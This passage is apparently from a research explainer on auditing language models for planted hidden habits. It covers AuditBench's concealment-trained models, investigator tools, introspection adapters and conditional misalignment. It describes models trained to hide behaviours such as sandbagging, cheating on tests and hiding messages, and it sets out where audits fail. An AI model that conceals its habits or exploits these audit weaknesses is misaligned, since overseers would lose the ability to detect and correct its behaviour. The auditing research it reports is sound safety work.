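The tester must already know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires examples of inputs with and without the trigger. But a tester who had those examples could run the model on them instead.

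The method also needs a random sample of real inputs, which the black-box tester in the theorem does not have. With such a sample, that tester could grade the model's replies and average the grades. By the inequality used in Srivastava's proof, about 740 graded replies would be enough for the same accuracy. The comparison therefore shows the value of seeing real requests, but gives little evidence about the value of seeing activations. Activations could still help a tester who has no real requests, if they contain signs of a trigger that nobody has encountered. AuditBench offers some evidence on whether they help.

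### How researchers plant a hidden habit

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 habits. Some habits, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others show up only under particular conditions. One is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes will be used as training data.

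Each habit was trained into the model in two ways. In one, the model learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the habit. In the other, it learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the habit in PRISM-4, without seeing any examples of the habit itself.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the exercise too easy. The researchers therefore built an automated interrogator, collected the conversations in which it got a confession, and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions, and these models confessed less. Combining 14 habits, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment gave 56 models.

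### How the investigator works

The investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and write instructions for it, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses about the hidden habit. Another model checks the guesses, and the run succeeds if any of the ten is right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

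Some of the tools are black-box. With prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator receives all the results.

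The white-box tools read or change the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, break activations down into labelled features, such as "AI governance". Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

The table shows how often the investigator found one habit, scepticism about laws regulating AI, in a model that had learned the habit from documents and learned to hide it by imitation.

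| Extra tool | Access | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box | 8 |
| Activation oracle | White-box | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 15 |

The three best tools across all 56 models were also black-box. Their success rates were 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, compared with 35.5% for chatting alone.

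A black-box tool can find a trigger without trying thousands of inputs, as happened with the habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. Chatting alone rarely revealed the habit, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. The training had left evidence of the trigger in outputs that didn't contain the habit, which Srivastava's theorem assumes can't happen.

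### What the comparison of tools shows

The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles used the target's activations on only 50 fixed, generic prompts. If a habit depends on a trigger that none of those prompts contains, those activations may contain little evidence of it. So, as with the follow-up questions, better results from black-box methods don't mean that activations contain less information than outputs.

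"Black-box" access here also includes writing the start of the model's reply and making it speak as the user. This is more access than most outsiders have, and an ordinary chat window allows neither. For someone with only a chat window, the relevant figure is closer to 35.5%.

The investigator often made poor use of its tools and evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, it never called the tool. When it had summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it asked the target about a third as many questions of its own as it did without them. In one case, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator still failed to guess that the model cheats. The tools might therefore rank differently with a more capable investigator.

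*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditors different resources, such as a codebase, and measured how much this changed the target's scores for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. The scores could depend on the context the auditor received, so a low score may reflect what the auditor knew as well as how the target behaves.

How the researchers had trained the target model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their habit from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation. It was only 22.2% on models that had learned the habit from conversations and learned to conceal it through KTO. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easier models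 would have greatly overestimated how well they worked on the harder ones.

All 56 models had a hidden habit, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none. This matters more because the investigator gets ten guesses, and nine of them can be wrong in a successful run. An investigator who correctly identifies the habit still hasn't predicted how often it will appear in use.

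### Making a model report its own habit

Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour when simply asked. Training a model to report habits that researchers have planted in it has worked better, but this requires access to the weights.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make all the copies describe their habits. Attaching the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original can produce a description of a habit that was not in the adapter's training data.

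An investigator with this adapter succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' revised results reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter did find signs of deliberate underperformance on tests in two models that ten detection methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier contest. With the adapter, 33% of these models' answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't do it, so a single such answer only about doubles the odds that the model is underperforming.

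Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for every model they audit, but their questions are generic, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds. To build the adapter, they run the model on up to 500 examples of its own training data and an equal number of neutral prompts. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gives a direction that should represent what the model has learned. They then train the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the learned behaviour in plain English, since otherwise it may start exhibiting that behaviour, for instance by replying in French.

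The method was tested on seven models with planted habits and one without, and each model was asked 100 questions five times. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The method's average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Shenoy and colleagues' kind of adapter. The older adapter's hit rate varied widely, from 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into its replies to 0.00 on one that switches to French entirely.

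Scoring each method on the best of five answers makes both look more accurate than they are. A hit rate of 0.66 is possible even if only about 19% of the individual answers are right, because 1 − (1 − 0.19)^5 is about 0.65. With the new adapters, 29% of answers confidently described a habit the model didn't have, down from 59% with the older adapter. An auditor who doesn't know the model's actual habits has to decide which descriptions to believe.

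There is fairly good evidence, though from only one model, that the adapter's reports depend on what the model has learned and don't simply repeat the training data the adapter was built from. The researchers built adapters from the same data at five stages of the French-switching model's training. The hit rate stayed at or below 0.08 until the model had largely learned the habit, and then rose above 0.50.

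Some reports also described broader behaviour than the training data did. A model trained to give false answers to trivia questions reported a general tendency to say untrue things, and it did have that tendency in some other settings. A language model used as a judge labelled 420 of the trained model's 500 answers as "broad" reports. The true number is probably much lower, because when Kutsyk and Zieliński had independent raters check a sample from three such models, the raters agreed with only about 30% of the "broad" labels.

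The adapters reveal the behaviour but not its trigger. The models' descriptions often paired the right behaviour with a false condition, such as switching to French when the user greets the model in Spanish. A forecaster would then know what to look for but not when or how often it will happen. Testing the suggested condition would show that it is wrong, but it wouldn't reveal the real trigger.

### Habits that nobody planted

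The success rates on planted habits could be higher or lower than the chance of finding an unplanted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so planted habits may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training. But their models were specifically trained to conceal their habits, and a model with an accidental habit might not have had that training.

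A model can learn conditional behaviour without anyone designing the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. A developer can mix harmless data with the bad data, train the model afterwards on examples of good behaviour, or add a prompt during training meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. In all three cases, the resulting model could look well behaved on standard tests and still be broadly misaligned when the input contained certain cues. These cues can be hard to guess in advance, and a developer who retested the model with the original questions could wrongly conclude that the method had worked.

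The self-reporting methods may also be weaker on habits that a model already had. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues planted a habit before training the adapter, so every model the adapter learned from shared it. The model then reported the habit in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted it afterwards. The adapter may partly have learned to report how a model differs from the others, and they would all share a habit that comes from a developer's main training.

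Scoring is also a problem, because researchers can mark a guess as right or wrong only if they know what they planted. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an investigator could find a real problem and still fail the run. For unplanted habits, the investigator could instead state a condition and predict how often the model will misbehave under it, then run the model and compare. This would check the investigator's discoveries but miss any trigger that nobody thought of.
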